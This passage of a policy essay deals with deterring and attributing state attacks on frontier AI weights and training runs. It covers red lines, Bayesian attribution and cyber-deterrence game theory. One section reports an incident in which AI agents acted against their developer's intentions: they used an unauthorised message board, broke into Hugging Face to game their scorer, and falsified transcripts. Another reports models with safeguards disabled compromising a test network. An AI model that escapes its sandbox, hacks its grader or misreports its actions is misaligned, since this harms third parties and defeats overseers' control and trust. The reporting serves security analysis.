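If A draws a sharp line, B stops just short of it and takes the training methods. If A blurs the line, a cautious B only maps the network, but a sceptical B steals the weights. Ambiguity therefore works better than precision only if B already takes A seriously. A government that has never responded to an attack on its AI industry has less reason to rely on ambiguity.

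A can also combine the two by making a firm promise about the weights and giving a vague warning about everything else. The cautious B would then still stop at mapping the network. The sceptical B would take the training methods, worth 24 units to it, because stealing the weights would now leave it 10 units worse off. In this example the combination does at least as well as either line alone against both kinds of B, but it depends on A keeping the firm promise.

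### Gradual probing

A rival can also approach a line in small steps, none serious enough to justify a strong response, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon shows how much a state can do without causing visible damage. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that China had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years, according to the American Security Project. China's aim was to be able to disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. The FBI identified about 200 compromised organisations. A government that waits for damage before responding gives its rival time to prepare to cause it.

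Unanswered probes also weaken a vague threat. Suppose A traces 30% of intrusions, and B initially thinks A is equally likely to punish all the intrusions it traces or none of them. If B carries out five intrusions and nothing happens, it should lower the probability that A punishes the intrusions it traces to about 14%. The expected punishment for stealing the weights then falls from 30 units to fewer than 9.

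B may be wrong, because A may have missed all five intrusions. But B cannot tell whether a government failed to see an intrusion or did not dare to respond. This is another reason detection matters as much to deterrence as the wording of the threat.

A can limit the problem by responding to small intrusions quickly and on a small scale, for example with a private protest that shows B what A has seen. It can also announce that it will judge a series of intrusions by their combined effect. But a protest may reveal how A detected the intruder, and A must still decide when the combined effect is too great.

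### Threats that a government comes to regret

A firm red line can also leave the state that drew it with only bad options. Suppose A has publicly promised to cut off B's access to advanced chips if B steals frontier weights. A then discovers a theft and is 60% sure that B did it, but A is also trying to end a war with B's help. A must either impose a penalty it no longer wants or show that its promises are unreliable.

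In August 2012 President Obama said that the movement or use of chemical weapons in Syria would be a red line. A year later a sarin attack killed at least a few hundred people in the Damascus suburbs. Obama asked Congress to approve military action, but support was weak and he did not strike. Russia and the United States instead agreed on a plan under which Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons. Critics argued that American threats lost credibility, while defenders replied that the threat of force had removed more weapons than air strikes would have. Syrian government forces used sarin again in 2017, so the agreement did not fully enforce the red line.

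A should therefore promise only what it would be willing to do even in bad circumstances. Expelling diplomats or restricting chip sales would hurt A less than a military strike, so B is more likely to believe A would do it. A can also promise a minimum response and leave itself free to go further. It should decide in advance how sure it must be of who attacked before it responds, since it may otherwise have to decide under public pressure.

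### The list given to Russia in 2021

Two policies, one fairly specific and one deliberately vague, give some idea of how red lines work in practice. The specific one dates from June 2021, when President Biden met President Putin in Geneva, a few weeks after a ransomware attack led the operator of a major American fuel pipeline to shut it down. Biden gave Putin a list of 16 sectors that the United States regards as critical infrastructure, including energy and water, and told him they should be off limits to attack. He also told reporters that the United States would respond with its own cyber capabilities if Russia broke the rules.

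Criminal attacks continued. In July the Russian-speaking gang REvil attacked the software firm Kaseya, affecting hundreds of businesses. In September another gang, BlackMatter, attacked an Iowa grain cooperative. Food and agriculture was on the list, but the gang disputed that the cooperative counted as critical infrastructure. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested several alleged members of REvil, saying it had acted at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the cooperation soon collapsed.

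The list was precise about sectors but much less clear about which acts it prohibited and who would be held responsible. It did not settle how far Russia had to answer for criminals on its territory, or whether quiet spying counted as an attack. It also covered so much of the economy that someone was almost certain to attack something on it, and the United States could not respond forcefully every time. Critics also complained that it implied attacks on anything else were acceptable. The arrests suggest that private pressure had some effect, at least while Russia had other reasons to cooperate.

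A similar list today would leave the status of AI data centres unclear. The American Security Project notes that they fall under several critical infrastructure sectors but are not a sector of their own, and that no single agency would lead the response to an attack on them. It recommends making them the seventeenth sector. This would give Washington a clearer set of assets to protect and an agency to monitor them, but a rival would not know from the designation alone what would happen if it attacked.

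### NATO and Article 5

NATO has deliberately left open which cyberattacks would trigger a collective response and what that response would be. Under Article 5 of its treaty, the allies regard an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. In 2014 they agreed that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, and that they would decide case by case. In 2021 they added that a series of serious cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack, which is one way to address gradual probing. Even if the allies invoke Article 5, each chooses the action it considers necessary.

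NATO has never invoked Article 5 over a cyberattack. Albania considered asking for it in 2022, after Iranian hackers disrupted its government systems, but broke off diplomatic relations with Iran instead. Coordinated cyberattacks on Poland's power system in December 2025 were more serious. *Crvena linija za Moskvu*, a report by the Serbian broadcaster Pink, describes an attempt to cause mass blackouts, which allied intelligence attributed to a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB.

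NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (July 2026) called Russia's cyber activities a threat to allied security. According to Pink, the allies also welcomed sanctions and said they were ready to respond at a time and in a manner of their choosing. UNN's *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China* reported that in December 2026 a senior NATO official, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, repeated that a large-scale cyberattack could justify invoking Article 5 in certain circumstances.

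The vague threshold let the allies respond without going to war or openly breaking a promise. But their response also showed Russia that an attack on a member's power system could bring no visible response beyond condemnation and sanctions. No ally has suffered a cyberattack on the scale of a conventional military assault. Article 5 may deter such attacks, or Russia may prefer smaller ones that it can more easily deny, and public evidence is not enough to tell which.

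An alliance also has a better reason to be vague than a single government such as A's, because its members would find it hard to agree on an exact line.

### A detailed policy and a brief statement

*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026 by researchers from RAND, the AI security firm Irregular and other organisations, proposes a way to get some benefits of both approaches. The US government would write a detailed, mostly classified internal policy to guide its agencies. It would also make a short, deliberately less specific public statement to influence its adversaries.

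The internal policy would set different levels of response for different kinds of hostile act. *AI Security Priorities* mentions weight theft, sabotage of infrastructure, attacks on supply chains and coercion of AI staff. It advises against a rigid public list of offences and penalties. It recommends that outside researchers first draft principles for a graduated response, map the government's existing legal powers and study how adversaries would interpret different positions. Officials would then have to get the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and several departments to agree, a job no office currently has.

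A's public statement might say, in one sentence, that A will treat the theft of advanced AI models, the sabotage of their training and attacks on the sites where they are trained as hostile acts, and will penalize those responsible. The internal policy would cover what A keeps private, such as how sure it must be before it acts and which minister can approve a response.

The split has a weakness that follows from the third of MIRI's conditions: a policy cannot deter a rival that has not seen it. Rivals will judge A by the public sentence and by A's past behaviour. They will gradually learn roughly where the line is if A's agencies follow the internal policy consistently, but otherwise the detailed document will have little effect on anyone outside the government. A can reduce the problem by telling B privately about the parts of the policy that matter most, as Biden did with his list.

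*AI Security Priorities* also warns that naming AI assets as strategic could advertise their value and vulnerability, and so encourage an attack. B would learn little from a public list of training sites that it could not learn from satellite images, although the list might show which sites A cares about most. A list of the places that store copies of the weights would be far more useful to a thief. A can avoid most of the problem by publicly naming the kinds of act that cross its red lines and keeping the list of assets in the internal policy.

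If a government sets no red lines, rivals may think the risk of attacking AI companies is acceptable, particularly because private firms own the assets and the government has made no clear promise to protect them. This danger seems greater for theft of weights than for attacks on compute, since rival intelligence services already know what frontier weights are worth.

### What governments have declared

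As of early December 2026, no government appears to have published a specific threat against states that steal frontier weights or attack AI training sites. The United States has come closest. *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), which the White House published in March and addressed partly to adversaries, promises to secure American data centres and AI models. It also warns that the government will not limit its responses to cyberspace, but it does not specify how the government would respond to an attack on a training site or a theft of weights.

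The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, orders the defence, energy and intelligence agencies to work with willing companies to protect their most advanced AI, for example by sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff and strengthening data centres. These measures are meant to make attacks harder, but the memorandum sets out no penalty for attackers. It also orders a classified annex within 90 days. The annex may go further, but it can deter a rival only if someone tells the rival what it contains.

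The memorandum also shows how quickly a declared position can lapse. It cancelled the Biden administration's October 2024 memorandum on AI, which *AI Security Priorities* still cited a month later as evidence that protecting American AI from foreign spies was official policy. Rivals may reasonably wonder whether one president's red lines will bind the next.

The most specific American threat concerns distillation, not the theft of weights. In an April memorandum, the White House accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and promised to share intelligence with AI companies and explore ways to hold those responsible to account, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. A House of Representatives committee had just advanced a bill that would publish a list of the organisations responsible and authorise sanctions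 on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Distillation leaves a trail of accounts and queries, so a red line against it is easier to monitor than one against weight theft, which may be part of the reason the United States has gone further on distillation.

The status of American data centres abroad is even less certain. The American Security Project points out that no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned AI sites in other countries, even after Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf facilities. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that if training clusters become concentrated abroad, the United States may have to make new commitments to defend them. President Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country,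 according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he enforces this, the United States will have fewer such sites to defend, but the status of existing ones will remain unsettled.

Neither the United Kingdom nor China appears to have a separate policy on attacks on AI assets, though NATO's position on cyberattacks covers the United Kingdom as a member. In September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China could also use this channel for private messages.

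In November Trump announced that he and President Xi would agree on "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one agreed point was that a human should always be involved in major military operations. Neither Trump nor Bessent mentioned a promise not to interfere with each other's AI programmes. The two governments could use the new channel to discuss one.

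Iran has set a more explicit red line, but as a potential attacker. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran would strike American economic targets, including AI data centres, if the war resumed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers*. The trigger is clear and the response fairly clear. Iran has shown that it can carry out the threat in the Gulf, though it cannot reach sites in the United States by the same means. Other governments may copy the approach, because data centres are valuable, hard to defend and usually less crowded than cities.

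In the invented case, A had announced no red lines before the intrusion, so B can claim that nobody told it corrupting a training run was out of bounds. Some of the allies whose help A needs for sanctions may sympathise. A can still draw a line now, but it should make clear that the line applies only to future attacks. Promising to punish the last attack would commit A to a response while it is only 60% sure that B was responsible.

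## Finding out what happened and who did it

A initially estimates a 60% chance that B was responsible, but this estimate rests on a few early clues. Before A acts on it, investigators have to confirm that the damage was deliberate, find out whether the weights left the network and assess how much harm the attack did. These answers also help identify the attacker, because A cannot judge who had a motive until it knows what the intruder was trying to do.

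### Sabotage or ordinary failure

Training runs often disappoint because of faulty chips, software errors or bad data, so most suspicions of sabotage will be wrong even if the developer has a good test for it. Suppose one disappointing run in fifty is sabotaged, and the test flags 90% of the sabotaged runs but also 10% of the others. Among 1,000 disappointing runs, it would flag 18 of the 20 sabotaged ones and 98 of the 980 others, so only about 16% of its alarms would be real.

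The developer can learn more by repeating part of the run. It takes a copy of the model saved before the trouble began and briefly trains it on different machines, with fresh copies of the data and software. If the model improves normally, something in the original data, software or machines caused the problem, and the developer can compare the originals with its records of what it approved.

A's engineers found altered training data. The alteration alone could have been a mistake. But the change came from the account of an employee who was on holiday, and someone had edited the log to hide it, which is hard to explain as an accident.

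Targets can overlook a foreign attack or suspect one that never happened. While Stuxnet was damaging Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage by their own people, as Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky recount in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020). The damage went on for more than a year, and European researchers found the malware because it had spread to computers around the world. In 2018 the US Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack.

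### Whether the weights left the network

Theft of model weights is hard to establish because copying leaves the original file unchanged. Investigators can check whether the intruder could reach the file, whether anyone opened it and whether enough data left the network to contain a copy. Only finding a copy elsewhere would confirm the theft.

Suppose the weights in A's case take up 4 terabytes. The logs show that the intruder's account opened the file, and that 1.5 terabytes went to a rented server abroad in the same week. That is too little for an exact copy, but a thief can shrink the file to about a quarter of its size by storing each number less precisely, with some loss of quality. The 1.5 terabytes could therefore hold the whole model, or they could be email and code. The logs go back only 90 days, so A's investigators cannot rule out an earlier theft. They estimate a 40% chance that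 the weights were taken.

An intruder with enough access can delete or change the logs, so a clean log is weak evidence that nothing happened. A clean log is much better evidence if the developer keeps a second copy on a separate system that the network's administrators cannot alter.

State A may get more evidence later if state B releases a model with the same odd behaviors as A's. The developer can prepare for this by training its model to give unusual answers to a few secret questions. But a model distilled from the outputs of A's model may show some of the same behaviors, so a resemblance would not prove that B had the weights. Intelligence agencies might get better evidence by finding out which model files B's engineers are using.

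### Estimating the loss

The sabotage delayed A. If the last clean copy of the model is seven weeks old and the developer needs another three weeks to check its systems, the run will finish about ten weeks late. The developer also has to pay for the wasted computing.

The damage from the suspected theft is much less certain. Suppose A is eight months ahead of B and a stolen copy would cut the lead to two months. With a 40% chance of theft, the expected loss is 2.4 months, but the actual loss is either nothing or six months. A's leaders need to see the six-month figure as well as the average, because the average alone could make a possible disaster look like a moderate setback.

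The people who make the estimate may also have an interest in the result. The developer may prefer a low figure that reassures customers and investors, while an agency that wants a strong response may favour a high one. A should ask someone without such an interest to check the estimate and to record separately what investigators know and what they assume.

### Evidence about the culprit

The first evidence investigators have is usually technical traces, such as the systems the intruder chose, the servers the attack came through, and the language and style of the malicious code. But Edwards, Furnas and colleagues point out in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (2017) that attackers can copy, alter or delete digital records and disguise an attack as an accident.

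Even an accurate trace may show only where an attack came from. If state A traces an intrusion to a building in state B, it still has to find out who was working there and whether B's government gave the order. In 2007, cyberattacks flooded Estonia's internet services with traffic, and many people blamed the Russian government. Russia denied responsibility, and Estonia eventually fined one of its own citizens, an ethnic Russian.

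Secret intelligence, such as an intercepted order or a report from an informant in B's security service, may show who approved the operation, which code almost never does. It is also harder to forge than code, although B or C could feed A false information through a double agent.

Motive is weaker evidence, because several states may want the same thing. It mainly helps show which explanations are consistent with one another. A should attribute each act separately, since B may have taken the weights while C corrupted the run.

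### Updating A's belief

A can use Bayes' rule to update its earlier judgement with new evidence. For each suspect, it multiplies the earlier probability by the chance of seeing this evidence if that suspect were guilty. It then divides each result by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose investigators find that the intruder used tools known from B's earlier operations and worked during B's office hours. They estimate a 0.7 probability of seeing this evidence if B did it, 0.3 if C did and 0.1 if anyone else did. If B's methods are easy to imitate, the estimates for C and for anyone else might be 0.6 and 0.4.

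| Suspect | Earlier belief | Chance of this evidence | Product | New belief | New belief if imitation is easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 60% | 0.7 | 0.420 | **82%** | **67%** |
| C | 25% | 0.3 | 0.075 | 15% | 24% |
| Anyone else | 15% | 0.1 | 0.015 | 3% | 10% |

The evidence raises A's confidence that B did it to 82% in the first case, but only to 67% in the second. If B did it, the evidence is equally likely in both cases. The cases differ in how easily someone else could have produced the evidence, which is usually harder to estimate. If the evidence were equally likely whoever did it, A would learn nothing from it.

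A must also avoid counting evidence twice. If two agencies report the same discovery and A treats the reports as independent, its belief in B rises from 82% to 92% with no new information. The starting figure can cause the same mistake. If analysts chose 60% partly because B often uses these tools, they have already counted some of the evidence.

These probabilities are estimates, and another team might choose different ones. The calculation still helps show where the teams disagree. For example, both may find B's involvement plausible and differ only over how well C could imitate B.

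### Private proof and public proof

An attacked state needs less evidence to convince itself than to convince the world. Its leaders can see intercepted messages and judge how reliable the source is. It can also show some of this evidence to close allies in secret. The attacker needs almost no proof, since it knows what it did, and one accurate detail in a private message may be enough to show that the attacked state knows too.

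Publishing the same evidence could expose an informant or show B which of its communications A can read. A may therefore keep its best evidence secret and publish the technical traces, which outsiders know an attacker can fake. Edwards and colleagues give the example of the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Many security experts doubted the US government's claim that North Korea was responsible until the FBI released more evidence.

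Even a government with good evidence may have reason to say nothing in public. Edwards and colleagues model the decision as a game between an attacker and a victim. An attacker is vulnerable if an accusation would hurt it, for example by damaging its alliances or exposing it to a counterattack. A victim who accuses a vulnerable attacker gains *g*. If the accusation does not hurt the attacker, the victim looks weak and loses *f*, and if it stays silent it pays a cost *n*, such as public anger. (The letter *f* is used here to avoid confusion with state C.)

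Let *v* be the probability that an accusation would hurt. Accusing then has an expected value of *v* × *g* − (1 − *v*) × *f*, against −*n* for silence, so it pays to accuse when

*v* > (*f* − *n*) / (*g* + *f*)

Suppose *g* is 30 units, *f* is 50 and *n* is 10. A should accuse B if it sees more than a 50% chance that the accusation would hurt B. If A thinks an accusation would hurt a guilty B 70% of the time, an 82% belief in B's guilt gives a 57% chance, so A should accuse B. A 67% belief gives only a 47% chance, so A should keep quiet. This version extends the game to include an innocent B and assumes that a false accusation is no worse than one that a guilty B ignores. A false accusation is probably worse, so A should set a higher threshold.

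Public anger can lower the threshold for an accusation without improving the evidence. If news of the intrusion leaks and raises the loss from staying silent to 30 units, A should accuse B once it is 25% confident that B was responsible. Edwards and colleagues think that growing public pressure led the United States to blame Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee in 2016, even though President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work.

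When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, it made sense for Syria to stay silent. Syria probably knew who was responsible, but it could not punish Israel, and accusing Israel without punishing it would have been humiliating. Edwards and colleagues conclude that better attribution rarely helps a victim that has no way to hurt the attacker. However, it can make peace between two states more stable if both get better at it, because a state that cannot identify its attackers expects to be a victim and may decide to attack first.

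### Hiding behind a more aggressive state

Edwards and colleagues model one attacker and one victim, but A has several suspects. Baliga and colleagues study a game with one defender and any number of possible attackers. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack, and it chooses whether to do so. The defender sees only a noisy signal of what happened, and decides whether to punish anyone.

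The signal can indicate an attack that didn't happen, fail to detect a real one or identify the wrong attacker. The defender wants to punish the guilty party but loses by punishing an innocent one. If punishing the guilty party is worth *y* to the defender and punishing an innocent one is worth *y* − 1, the defender punishes a suspect when it thinks the probability of guilt is above 1 − *y*. For example, if *y* is 0.25, the defender has to be more than 75% sure.

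An attacker compares its gain with how much an attack would raise its chance of punishment, since false alarms could get it punished even if it does nothing. Suppose state A punishes state B half the time after one kind of signal, and never otherwise. The signal appears after 70% of B's attacks and in 10% of periods when B doesn't attack. Attacking raises B's chance of punishment by (0.7 − 0.1) × 0.5, or 30 percentage points, so B attacks if its gain is worth more than 30% of the harm it would suffer from punishment.

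One state's aggression encourages others to attack because the more a victim suspects one state, the less it suspects the rest. Suppose states B and C attack state A equally often, and A finds a clue that appears in 70% of C's attacks and 30% of B's. A is 70% sure that C did it. If B starts attacking twice as often as C, A is only 54% sure after finding the same clue. If A must be 60% sure before it punishes anyone, C now escapes punishment for an attack that A would have punished before. C therefore attacks more, even though it has no contact or common interest with B.

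Baliga and colleagues prove that the game always has exactly one equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. They use this equilibrium to examine which improvements in attribution strengthen deterrence.

| Change in A's attribution | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|
| A detects more attacks and correctly identifies who carried out the new ones | Stronger |
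| A detects more attacks and is as good as before at telling attackers apart | Stronger |
| A has fewer false alarms | Stronger |
| A misses some attacks that it used to detect but could not pin on the right state | Stronger |
| A detects more attacks, but the new ones are hard to tell from another state's | May be weaker |
| A finds conclusive proof in some cases that it was already willing to punish | May be weaker |

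Missing an attack can be better than blaming the wrong attacker, because a misattributed attack makes the evidence against another suspect less reliable. In one example, Israel and Saudi Arabia can each attack Iran. Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks and punishes a suspect only if it is more than 75% sure. At first, Israel uses 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses 50%. Then Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look like Saudi attacks.

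Iran can no longer trust signs of a Saudi attack, so it stops acting on them, and Saudi Arabia starts to attack at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, so Iran's belief that Israel is guilty falls from 76% to 62%. Iran then stops punishing Israel too, and Israel starts to attack whenever it can.

Another example shows how conclusive proof can backfire. The United States sometimes receives an alert that points to North Korea, and punishes North Korea after two thirds of these alerts. American investigators then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but they find it in only a quarter of attacks. Alerts without the code now look more like false alarms, so the United States punishes North Korea after only a third of them. North Korea then attacks at a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter.

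These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's attribution is. A defender that improves its attribution in secret can only gain, but the improvement will not deter anyone until rivals learn of it. The game also assumes that the defender is willing to punish a proven culprit and that the culprit will not retaliate, so it leaves out much of what makes governments hesitate. The examples are calculations, not observations of how states behave, but the mechanism requires only that governments blame the most likely suspect and that attackers know this.

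A defender can do better by committing in advance to how it will respond. Baliga and colleagues find that it should usually promise more punishment after a clear signal of an attack, but sometimes less after an ambiguous one, because once the promise deters most attacks, a larger share of ambiguous signals are false alarms. In one example, commitment moves the defender from punishing half the time after either kind of signal to punishing three quarters of the time after a clear signal and never after an ambiguous one. A could write such a rule into the internal policy that *AI Security Priorities* recommends.

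*Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that cannot attribute attacks perfectly but can signal how hard it can retaliate. In some equilibria these signals deter the attacker, so a state can make up for some of its uncertainty about who attacked it by signaling its ability to retaliate.

### An attack that no state ordered

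In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had turned off some of their safeguards. It had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* describes the break-in as the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out a whole attack against its developer's intentions.

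Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the program that scored their test worked. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to cheat.

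Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous system had carried out the attack but that the company did not know which model was involved. It had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and within hours it had reconstructed the timeline and separated real damage from decoys. It still knew very little about who was responsible.

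Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* reports that the sophistication of the attack made Hugging Face suspect a leading AI company, but only OpenAI could confirm the suspicion. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the break-in the next day, told Hugging Face and went public on 21 July. A state that had ordered such an attack would have had no reason to come forward. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that people familiar with the investigation told Reuters the FBI had heard about the attack before OpenAI noticed it.

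Parts of the attack appeared to come from the accounts of uninvolved Hugging Face users, because the agents used login credentials that those users had accidentally exposed online. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face also corrected its published account of the part other organisations played on 30 July. An unknown third party had set up an outside testing system and labelled it with the name of an established benchmark.

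Even the attacker's own records were imperfect. METR found that the agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read the transcripts. METR had access to more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, but still warned that its data were incomplete and that it had relied on often unreliable AI agents to analyse them. A state would have far less evidence if a foreign AI agent broke into its developer's network.

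The incident also shows why finding the source of an attack is not enough to make a state responsible for it. Article 8 of the UN International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility, which appears in ICRC's *International Law Commission Report*, makes a state responsible for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Mačák argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate tests, so proving any one is enough. No government instructed, directed or controlled the OpenAI agents, so the United States was not responsible for the break-in under this rule, even though an American company was running them.

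Article 8 refers to a "person or group of persons", and an AI agent is neither, so the natural approach is to ask about the people who run the agent. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign that used its model Claude. IAPS notes that humans were directing the work. If those people worked for a state agency, their conduct would count as the state's even without Article 8. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) treats state bodies, private actors that exercise government powers and groups under state direction as separate categories.

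It is unsettled whether a state is responsible for an agent that its government launches and then loses control of. Existing rules make a state responsible for its armed forces even when they disobey orders, so it would be odd if a state could avoid responsibility by using software that disobeys. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) argues that legal responsibility increasingly depends on effects, causation and foreseeability. On that approach, a government that had already seen its agents escape once would struggle to call the next escape an accident. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

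An article in Just Security warns that an AI agent that went out of control during a government's hacking mission could cause much more dangerous escalation than the OpenAI agents did. The victim would see a hostile state's tools attacking a real target and might reasonably conclude that the state had ordered the attack.

For A, this means the 15% it gave to "anyone else" must include AI agents that nobody told to attack, perhaps even those of A's own developer. Such agents might damage a training run for reasons that no analysis of state motives would suggest. B could also now admit that the intruder was its agent but claim to have lost control of it. A could test that claim by looking at what B did next. OpenAI told its victim within about a day of finding the link. If B had known for weeks and kept the stolen data, its claim would be hard to believe.

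Companies that share information quickly can clear up such cases before governments accuse each other. Arnold and Llerena argue that the incident shows the need for stronger information-sharing requirements. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked better sharing of incidents and threat intelligence as the second most important task in AI security, after a national deterrence strategy.

### How attribution fails

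An attacker can plant evidence that points to another state, a tactic called a false flag. American officials say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers prefer to imitate a state that is already aggressive and easy to detect and identify, because the victim will readily blame it. B is A's main suspect, so it is the obvious state for C to imitate.

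A should suspect a false flag if nearly all the evidence against B is of a kind that outsiders can copy and A's spies find no sign of the operation inside B. Neither sign is conclusive, because B may be good at keeping secrets, or may plant clumsy clues against itself so that it can claim someone framed it.

A state that has been attacked can also rush to blame the usual suspect. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action against Iraq, someone broke into American military computers through Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Wolitzky told MIT News that a habit of retaliating against Russia and China would let North Korea and Iran attack without being punished.

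This failure is hard to see from inside, because each new clue seems to confirm what everyone already thinks. One sign of it is that analysts can't name a finding that would make them suspect C instead. A can ask them to write down such findings before the technical results arrive, and have a separate team make the best case against C. If C's attacks become more frequent while A concentrates on B, A may already have made the mistake.

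The opposite mistake is to demand near-certainty. If A insisted on being 95% sure, it would need another independent piece of evidence about four times as likely if B were guilty as if B were innocent. It might never find one, and a careful attacker will try not to leave any. A state may be making this mistake if it keeps asking for more analysis without agreeing on what result would be enough, while new intrusions go unanswered. Delay can also rule out responses that work only while the attack is under way.

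At 82%, A would still be wrong about B almost one time in five. That may be acceptable for a private protest, which does little harm to an innocent state, but not for destroying a building in B. A therefore needs a different standard of proof for each possible response.

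## Deciding at the right speed

After an intrusion, state A has to stop the attack quickly, because each hour gives the intruder more time to copy weights or corrupt training. It can usually take longer to decide how to respond, because the evidence improves with time and retaliating can't undo a theft.

A can stop an attack quickly because it rarely needs to know who is responsible. Disconnecting a server works equally well against B, C or a criminal gang. To punish an attacker, A must first identify it, which takes longer. Hugging Face reconstructed the July break-in within hours but learned only days later that OpenAI's agents had carried it out. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Knowing who was responsible emerged as a key need before they could shape an international response.

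### How fast attacks run

Security companies measure breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and its first move to another part of the network. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, down from an implied average of about 48 minutes in 2024, and the fastest at 27 seconds. ReliaQuest's *2026 annual cyber threat report* (2026) gives an average of 34 minutes and a fastest time of four minutes. Stealing data usually takes longer. In the fastest cases in Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), attackers took 72 minutes from first access to theft, a quarter of the previous year's time.

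All three companies sell protection against such attacks and draw on their own cases. CrowdStrike's average also covers only attackers who want money, as CyberScoop notes, and spies have less reason to hurry. ReliaQuest finds that some attackers now move quickly while others stay hidden in a network for long periods. A state may do both, spending months getting into position and an hour on the theft. A's intruder corrupted the training run for six weeks before anyone noticed, so even a perfect response on the day of discovery would have come six weeks after the damage began.

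The size of the weights gives the developer some time. A's weights take up 4 terabytes, or about 1 terabyte if the thief compresses them. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the compressed copy would take a little over two hours to transfer. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from that part of the network to a tenth of that speed, the transfer would take 22 hours. That is enough time for someone to notice and disconnect the machine, provided they don't need a minister's approval first.

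AI can now run long attacks without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and the models' only instruction was to take control of the fictional company's research systems, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's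 GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ones:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
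- One of the standard Windows security features was off, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no login credentials.

The missing defenders matter most for A's planning. Fifteen hours is plenty of time for an alert security team to intervene, but it is also short enough to fit between a Friday evening and a Saturday morning, when fewer staff may be watching. The models may not be much better at hiding than their predecessors. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 52% of tests of evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

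Future attackers will probably have better tools. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI also thinks that models with downloadable weights could match the Zero Energy result in 2027, as Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports. An attacker who runs such a model on their own machines can remove its safeguards.

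### What to authorise in advance

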